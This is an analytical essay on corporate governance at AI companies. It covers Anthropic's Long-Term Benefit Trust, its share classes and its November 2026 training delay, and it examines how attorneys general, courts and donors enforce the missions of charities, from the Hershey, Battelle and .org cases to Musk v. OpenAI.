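Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the board's seven directors. It added Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Kreps, whom the trust had also elected, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had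 a conflict of interest.

For about five months, the trust had no working majority. If its directors had all voted to delay a model and the other three had disagreed, Amodei would have decided. The trust could have ended this at any time by filling the seat, so the vacancy is evidence about how actively the trustees used their power, not how much they had.

The trustees have also changed often. Only one of the five trustees Anthropic's board chose in 2023 remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Two of the original trustees left in 2026, and Anthropic quoted both of them praising its leadership. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined as they left. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

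There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid annoying its managers, even if he or she owns no shares. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two after leaving the trust before working for the company would reduce that risk.

The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair. The first trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and none of the current four has a comparable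 background. Experience of running large institutions may help trustees choose capable directors, but it is less useful for deciding whether a safety test was good enough.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its share sale, describes five classes of stock. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains how these classes separate control rights from cash-flow rights.

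| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
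| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

OpenAI's Class N stock gives the OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint directors, which is almost the opposite of what Anthropic's Class N stock does.

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can elect all three by themselves. Anthropic cannot dilute their single share by issuing more stock. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

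Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted to insulate its leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. It has done so, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares in the filing that their votes would generally not change the result.

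The founders will probably keep this power for many years, because five of the seven would have to leave before it lapsed. Once it lapses, according to KSL, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Until then, the founders run the company, but the trust's directors can outvote them if all four seats are filled and the four agree.

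Zinner adds, however, that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority. If whoever holds the right of approval refused every candidate, the trust would be in the same position as after Kreps resigned.

### What the trust can stop

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but according to other descriptions it only has a right to advance notice of them. The known terms support the narrower account. Under the filing, Class T stock can elect and remove directors but has no other vote on general shareholder matters. According to loops, the pre-listing charter also required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently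 capable model or of a majority of the company's shares.

Advance notice still gives the trust something close to a veto. Suppose Anthropic planned to hand a powerful model to another company and a majority of the board supported the deal. The trustees would receive notice, and if they objected, they could ask the directors they had elected to vote against it. If one refused, the trustees could replace that director with someone who agreed with them, and the new majority could then cancel the deal.

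That process is slower than an order from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release directly. It also requires the trustees to find a replacement quickly, but they took months to replace Kreps. The known terms don't require Anthropic to notify the trust before it releases an ordinary new model to customers, the decision in which safety and revenue are most likely to conflict.

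The directors could act on such a release without any instruction from the trust. The trust chose both directors on the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. Choosing them may be the trustees' most practical way to affect safety, because two directors who study the test results can raise doubts before managers have committed to a launch date.

### Who can overrule the trustees

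Published accounts of how shareholders can override the trust seem to contradict one another, mainly because they describe rules from different years. In 2023 Morley and colleagues listed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or, only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

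Anthropic called this last power a "failsafe", arguing that nobody could expect to get such a new structure right the first time. It said the majority required to use the power would grow as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch, a project that assessed AI companies' safety practices, objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The objection was reasonable because Anthropic had not published the size of the majority, and a trust that 60% of stockholders could abolish would be much weaker than one that took 90% to abolish.

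According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of a later charter, shareholders with 85% of the voting power could change the trust's rights starting a year after the phase-in ended. An alternative test involved 75% of the founders' voting common stock. The 85% test is hard to meet because any group with more than 15% of the votes could block a change. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's model over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could still end the arrangement.

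Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026, and loops found no provision in the amended charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as that of large majorities of shareholders. loops therefore inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had not published.

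The October filing shifted power again. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The new Class E stock fits his reading, because Anthropic gave employees votes on only a few matters, probably including the trust's future. The founders' share of the vote also makes it very hard for outside investors to act alone. If the old 85% test applied to the general vote today, the founders could block any proposal with their 50.1% and pass one with the support of about 70% of the Class A votes.

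Outside shareholders, then, can probably no longer remove the trust without the founders, but the founders can probably overrule it if enough employees support them. This protects the trust well from a hedge fund that wants faster growth, but much less well in a dispute between the trustees and the founders, which is the dispute the trust would most need to survive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, 97% of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. If directors elected by Anthropic's trust dismissed Dario Amodei, enough employees might side with the founders within days to let them overrule the trust.

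### The training delay of November 2026

The trust is not known to have publicly opposed Anthropic's managers on any decision. It has had opportunities to comment, including in the trustees' commentary that closes Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), although the company publishes that report itself. The trustees may disagree in private, since they can speak to the chief executive whenever they like and may achieve more that way than by quarrelling in public. Outsiders cannot tell whether they do this or simply agree with him.

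In its clearest recent case of giving up speed for safety, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

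These decisions probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, though nobody has published a figure. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost about $775 million in revenue. The pause on releases may be more expensive, since it keeps finished products from customers who could buy a competitor's model instead. Anthropic can partly offset these losses by using some of the idle training computers to serve customers or run smaller experiments.

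The safety benefit of the training delay may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors have no obligation to wait. Amodei said the delay was meant to give Anthropic's staff time to improve the company's security, and the estimate does not count what they might achieve in the six extra weeks.

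The decision was also slightly surprising, because Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and he thought a slowdown would be useful only if the whole industry joined it. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look normal to investors. The delay was announced less than two weeks after those investors had bought their shares, which is good evidence that the company was willing to make such sacrifices, at least of this size.

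There is no public sign that the trust asked for the delay or had to approve it. Its influence may have been indirect, since directors it elected make up the board's safety committee, and Amodei knows that the trust could in principle help remove him. But he had himself argued for slowing AI development, so he did not need a trustee to persuade him. He could presumably also restart training early without asking the trust.

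The founders' voting power probably did more to make the delay possible. A chief executive who holds back products days after a listing would normally worry about angry shareholders, but at Anthropic those shareholders cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. The same power would protect a founder who wanted to release a dangerous model. The trust was designed for that case, but nobody knows how well it would work.

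### Judgement without shares

The best argument for the trust is that its members hold no stock, so they lose nothing when the company's value falls. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. If a safety delay lowered the price by 1%, each would lose more than $200 million. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their incentive to avoid such a delay but doesn't remove it.

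The trust also has an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, because its trustees don't have to choose between a safer product and more money for charity. The foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $2 billion that it could otherwise have given away. Anthropic has kept its philanthropic money separate from the trust. It put about 5% of its shares, worth some $75 billion at the same price, into a Public Benefit Fund that may support charities and people who lose their jobs to AI.

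The trustees have no financial stake, which makes it easier for them to judge decisions fairly, but they depend on Anthropic for almost everything they know about its models. Morley and colleagues report that the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse to protect confidential customer information, for example, or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. Those exceptions sound sensible, but the company makes the first decision about whether they apply. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty getting information in 2023, even though they governed the company directly.

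Secrecy makes the trust's power harder to assess. In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might limit which directors the trust can choose. Anthropic's mission gives it a strong reason to publish them. An investor deciding whether to buy the stock can rely on the summary in a prospectus, but the public needs the actual terms to know whether the trustees could stop a dangerous model.

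Corporate-law scholars disagree more about how long arrangements like the trust last than about the good intentions behind it. Stavros Gadinis of UC Berkeley told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's high offer without breaching their duties, even if they had thought he would be a bad owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that objection. The founders and the trust further protect Anthropic from an unwanted buyer, who could not gain control even by buying every share on the market.

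A takeover is an outside threat, however, and the founders and the trust would probably resist it together. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Lawfare podcast host Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and studies unequal voting rights, discussed the harder problem of what could make a commitment to safety last when it was in stark tension with profit. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) similarly asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

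Unequal votes help only while the people who hold them stay committed to the mission. Founders can change their minds, and if nobody else can replace a company's directors, it may keep a bad policy as easily as a good one. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that executives can judge their own work well, because people in Silicon Valley often believe that whatever they are building is good for humanity. Most of the trustees built their careers elsewhere, so they could correct for this if they were willing to disagree with founders who know far more about the technology.

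### Suppliers who own shares without votes

Anthropic has withheld votes from the companies it depends on most. After the listing, but before the sale of some extra shares, Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock and Google owned 13.4%. Both hold Class N stock. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft, Micron and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the public one. Most of these companies sell chips or computing power to Anthropic.

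Suppliers can still have leverage over the company through their contracts. Zinner describes agreements that control when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Google, for example, has promised up to $10 billion more on certain conditions. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a safety decision. But Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and its offer to hire the staff helped reverse the board's decision.

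The listing has reduced this dependence for now. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales, and it owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026, nearly all of it for computing. It can afford a delay of a few weeks without asking anyone for money. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion over a longer period, and it can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors provide more capital. If the trust's directors imposed a year-long pause, Anthropic would still have to pay for computers it had ordered expecting to sell new models.

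## Enforcement by attorneys general, courts and regulators

Unlike an ordinary company, a charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for giving away its main asset, and the people it exists to help usually have no right to go to court. They can only complain to a public official, normally the state attorney general, who can demand a charity's records and ask a court to block a sale, recover money or remove directors. Delaware's attorney general used these powers in the dispute over Howard Hughes's medical institute, and the lawsuit led to a new board.

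### Who may sue

Some states also let people close to a charity sue. California's leading case is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which a minority of a medical college's trustees sued the majority for changing the kind of medicine it taught. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI reproduced by FindLaw, explains that the state's supreme court let the trustees sue because it saw practical problems in leaving all enforcement to one official. The supreme court also wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits, but it expected those to come from the general public rather than from a handful of trustees.

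Directors are well placed to enforce a charity's purpose because they see its contracts and attend its meetings, but the majority can often vote a dissenting director off the board. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that a director who has already sued may continue the case after losing the seat, but a former director generally can't start one. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley therefore gave up the option of suing as directors when they left OpenAI's board in 2023 without having filed a case.

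Donors have a weaker position, and in many states they cannot sue unless the gift agreement gives them that right. California law is more permissive. In a 2005 case, a court there allowed a donor to sue the University of California, Los Angeles, for allegedly failing to hire a qualified surgeon for a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had funded. The gift required the money to move to another medical school if the university did not meet the donor's terms.

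Members of the public can almost never sue on their own. California's attorney general can choose to let a private person bring a case in the state's name, but keeps control of the case.

### Why attorneys general rarely sue

Most attorneys general have very few people to supervise charities. Cindy Lott and colleagues at Columbia University and the Urban Institute counted about 355 full-time equivalent staff in state charity offices in 2016, in a country with more than a million charities. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time person. Much of the offices' work concerns fraudulent fundraising, which is easier to prove than a gradual change of purpose.

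State attorneys general also have little information. Charities publish annual tax returns, which give totals for income, spending and pay but few details of a subsidiary's contracts. A state lawyer who read OpenAI's returns could not have worked out how much its investors were entitled to before the nonprofit received any excess profit.

Politics affects which cases attorneys general choose. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many later run for governor. A threat to a local employer or hospital can attract a lot of attention, but few voters will notice if a charity gets a poor price for a patent. Attorneys general who do act usually settle, because a long trial could take up most of a small office's time.

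### Battelle and the Xerox patents

Gordon Battelle left most of his estate to create a research institute in Columbus, Ohio. In 1944 the Battelle Memorial Institute agreed to develop a dry copying process that its inventor, Chester Carlson, had offered to more than twenty companies without success. The institute would pay for the research and keep 60% of the proceeds. It licensed the process to a small maker of photographic paper, which later renamed itself Xerox, and eventually exchanged its rights for Xerox shares that became worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

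In the early 1970s Ohio's attorney general argued in a county probate court that Battelle had departed from its founder's will. The will provided for charitable gifts as well as research, but Battelle had kept and reinvested most of its new wealth. In 1975 Battelle settled and agreed to distribute about $80 million.

The settlement enforced part of the founder's purpose and cost Battelle a lot of money. But much of that money stayed in Columbus, where about $36 million paid for a convention centre, the kind of project that local politicians wanted but that had little to do with invention. The attorney general also acted long after Battelle had chosen its licensee and taken shares in it, so he could redirect the profits but not change how anyone used the technology.

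### The abandoned sale of Hershey

The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey exists to run a free boarding school for poor children in Hershey, Pennsylvania. In 2002 it held about 31% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes, and more than half of its wealth was in Hershey stock. The trustees decided to diversify, as HHMI's trustees had done in 1985. According to the Hershey trustees, a lawyer in the attorney general's office had raised the issue with them months earlier.

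News of the planned sale broke in July 2002, and employees and residents protested. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a county court to stop the sale. He argued that charitable trusts exist to benefit the public, and that a buyer might close factories and damage the town. On 4 September the judge barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale while the case continued. Two weeks later they voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing gum company.

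Fisher protected the town more than the school. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that abandoning the sale cost the trust about $850 million, though Hansmann and Thomsen dispute their study. A school with roughly 1,200 pupils and more than $5 billion may not have needed the extra money, and Milton Hershey, who built the town, would probably have cared about its future. But the trust's purpose was to educate children, and diversifying would have made its income safer. Fisher lost the election, and Pennsylvania changed its law that November to require trustees in such cases to consider the effect on the community and to notify the attorney general before selling control.

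### The .org registry

Internet addresses ending in .org belong mostly to nonprofits and community groups. A nonprofit called the Public Interest Registry keeps the master list of more than ten million such addresses and charges about $10 a year for each. Its parent charity, the Internet Society, used roughly $50 million a year from the registry to promote an open internet. In November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

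At a spending rate of 4%, the proceeds of the sale would have given the Internet Society about $45 million a year, slightly less than it was already receiving. As the Internet Society argued, this income would have been more secure because it would no longer have depended on demand for .org addresses. The sale was riskier for the nonprofits that used those addresses. A few months earlier, ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's address system, had removed the limit on .org prices. Ethos offered to keep increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, which would still have allowed the price to more than double. The registry would also have taken on $360 million of debt to help pay for its own purchase.

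ICANN could stop the sale because its contract with the registry required its consent to a change of control. It asked for more information and postponed its decision several times. On 15 April 2020, the day before its board was due to vote, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, sent a letter urging it to refuse. He supervised ICANN as a California charity and could investigate its directors, but he could not order the Internet Society to keep the registry. The board put off the vote again, then rejected the sale on 30 April. It objected to the debt and to replacing a nonprofit with an owner that had to serve its investors.

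ICANN's refusal made the Internet Society, a charity, give up more than a billion dollars, and it protected nonprofits around the world rather than one town. It is hard to know how much Becerra's letter mattered, because ICANN had already faced months of protest. The contract was probably more important, because ICANN had to prove only that its refusal was reasonable, not that the Internet Society had breached a charitable trust. The veto did not restore the price limit, however, and ICANN was free to approve a different buyer later.

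### Fair value from converting health insurers

In the 1980s and 1990s, dozens of American nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies so they could sell shares. When a charity converts, the value it has built up must normally stay in charitable use. In early California conversions, charities often received a small fraction of what the new shares soon proved to be worth, because the insurers' own managers supplied much of the evidence on price and sometimes bought shares themselves.

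Blue Cross of California, one of the state's largest insurers, moved most of its business into a subsidiary called WellPoint and in 1993 sold about a fifth of the subsidiary to the public. Blue Cross argued that because the nonprofit parent still existed, it had not converted and owed nothing to charity. Consumer groups and legislators objected, and the state agency that regulated health plans insisted on a payment. Blue Cross completed its conversion in 1996, which created two health foundations with about $3 billion between them.

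In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and most of its intellectual property into a subsidiary. This resembled Blue Cross's first step, although OpenAI's nonprofit was to receive all profits above the caps on investors' and employees' returns. The WellPoint case gave opponents of OpenAI's restructuring a strong precedent for demanding full payment for whatever the nonprofit gave up. Many states also passed laws in the 1990s that required nonprofit hospitals and insurers to notify a public official or get approval from one before converting. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner used such a law to reject WellPoint's $1.37 billion purchase of the insurer CareFirst, finding that CareFirst's directors had not properly sought a fair price and that its executives would have received large bonuses.

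A fair-value payment protects a nonprofit's money better than its mission. The two California foundations could pay for clinics, but they had no say over whom WellPoint insured or what it charged. Politicians can also divert the money. In 2002, an election year, New York's legislature gave the state 95% of the proceeds from Empire Blue Cross's conversion, and the state used much of the money to raise health workers' pay.

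### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor could enforce a nonprofit's mission, as these officials had. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in federal court in August 2024. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it by turning a nonprofit meant to share its technology into a closed, profit-seeking business. He accused Microsoft of helping them.

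Under California law, a charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose and a clear intention to create a trust. Nobody had signed a document called a trust, so Musk relied on OpenAI's founding papers and emails. In September 2017, Musk threatened to stop giving money unless OpenAI committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Two months later, Brockman wrote in private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports evidence that Musk had considered converting OpenAI himself. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion to end the case before trial that no charitable trust existed, and that Musk could not have enforced one anyway.

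Musk's best chance to stop OpenAI's restructuring was his March 2025 request that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, block it until the trial. She refused because she considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, but she offered an early trial. According to Fortune (2025), she indicated that she would have been inclined to block the plan if there was a trust. OpenAI completed its recapitalization that October, six months before the trial began.

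In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk could sue as a donor and let his claim go to trial. OpenAI had objected that much of his money reached it through donor-advised funds, accounts whose managers legally own the money and take the donor's advice on where to send it. The dispute over his right to sue continued after the trial started. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes briefs filed during that period on whether OpenAI had "solicited" his donations, as a California statute uses the term.

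#### What Musk asked for

In January 2026, Musk sought between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). By the trial, he wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him, and he also wanted Altman off the board and the for-profit structure undone. OpenAI called the change a "legal ambush" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms*, 2026).

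The new demands fit the claim much better, since a donor who says others took money from a charity should want the charity to get it back. But Musk also owned a competing AI company, xAI, and had offered to buy OpenAI in February 2025. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that OpenAI accused him of making a sham $97.3 billion bid to disrupt its fundraising. A competitor can bring a valid claim, and few other donors could have paid for one this large. Still, Musk's motives gave OpenAI an effective defence, and winning would have helped xAI whether or not it helped the charity.

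#### The verdict on timing

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so he needed to show that his claim arose no earlier than August 2021. He said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which the companies agreed to in January 2023. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

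The documents gave OpenAI a strong argument that Musk had known about its for-profit company. Altman had sent him draft terms for the company in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk could reply that he had not known everything. FindLaw records no evidence that Altman told him the details of the profit cap or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit.

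On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims that day, including the one against Microsoft (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No decision from that court is known. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and Goldman reports that she suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. After the verdict, OpenAI's lawyer said the company was preparing to pursue its own claims against Musk for abusing the legal process,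 according to *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk, Says His OpenAI Lawsuit Was Too Late* (2026).

#### The question no court decided

No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, or even whether Musk's gifts created one. The jury did not go past the first question on its verdict form. In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers found only that there was enough evidence for a trial. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, but that agreement is not a ruling that the charity acted lawfully.

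OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict "a substantive one" because, in his view, it meant that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. This argument has some merit, since investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI while Musk watched, and time limits exist partly to protect people in their position. But a late claim can still be true. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) describes the verdict as a statement about timing, not purpose, and concludes that it shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's rules.

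A ruling for Musk might also have had little to do with safety. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on the dangers of AI because the case concerned a charity's assets. To find that OpenAI's founders had misused those assets, a court would not have needed to consider whether its models were safe.

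The verdict does not prevent the state from acting. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust claim, so the office could in theory challenge the 2019 transfer until 2029. It is unlikely to do so after negotiating the terms of the recapitalization, unless it learns that OpenAI withheld something important.

### Stopping a deal before it closes

Outsiders had the most effect when they could act before a deal closed. The Hershey trustees and the Internet Society lost the gain they had hoped for when their deals were stopped, but nobody had to return money or shares. By the time Musk's case reached a jury, OpenAI's investors and employees already held ordinary stock in the new company. To undo that, a judge would have had to take property from thousands of people, many of whom had done nothing wrong. The attorneys general negotiated while OpenAI still needed them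 not to sue, and they obtained commitments on control and safety that Musk did not win in court.

Having a single transaction with a named buyer and a price also made enforcement easier. ICANN's board could read the terms of the .org sale and vote on them. OpenAI changed over six years through a subsidiary, three large investments from Microsoft and several rewritten contracts, and each step looked like a modest extension of the one before. This made it hard to say when any breach had happened, the question that decided Musk's case. Battelle's conduct was also gradual, but Ohio could still order a remedy because the money was available to distribute.

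A safety mission is more likely to fail gradually, through a series of decisions, than through a sale. A company might shorten its tests, close a safety team and release a model a month early without needing approval under charity law. An attorney general would usually learn of these decisions afterwards, and a judge would hesitate to overrule directors on a technical question. Agreements that give the state regular information can help the attorney general learn of such decisions sooner, but they don't give the state's lawyers the expertise to judge whether a model is safe.

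Finally, the enforcer needs a clear right to act. ICANN's contract gave it that right, and the law gave it to the attorneys general, but Musk spent well over a year establishing his. However, officials with undisputed authority also have their own interests. For example, the concessions the California Attorney General announced in 2025 included a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.
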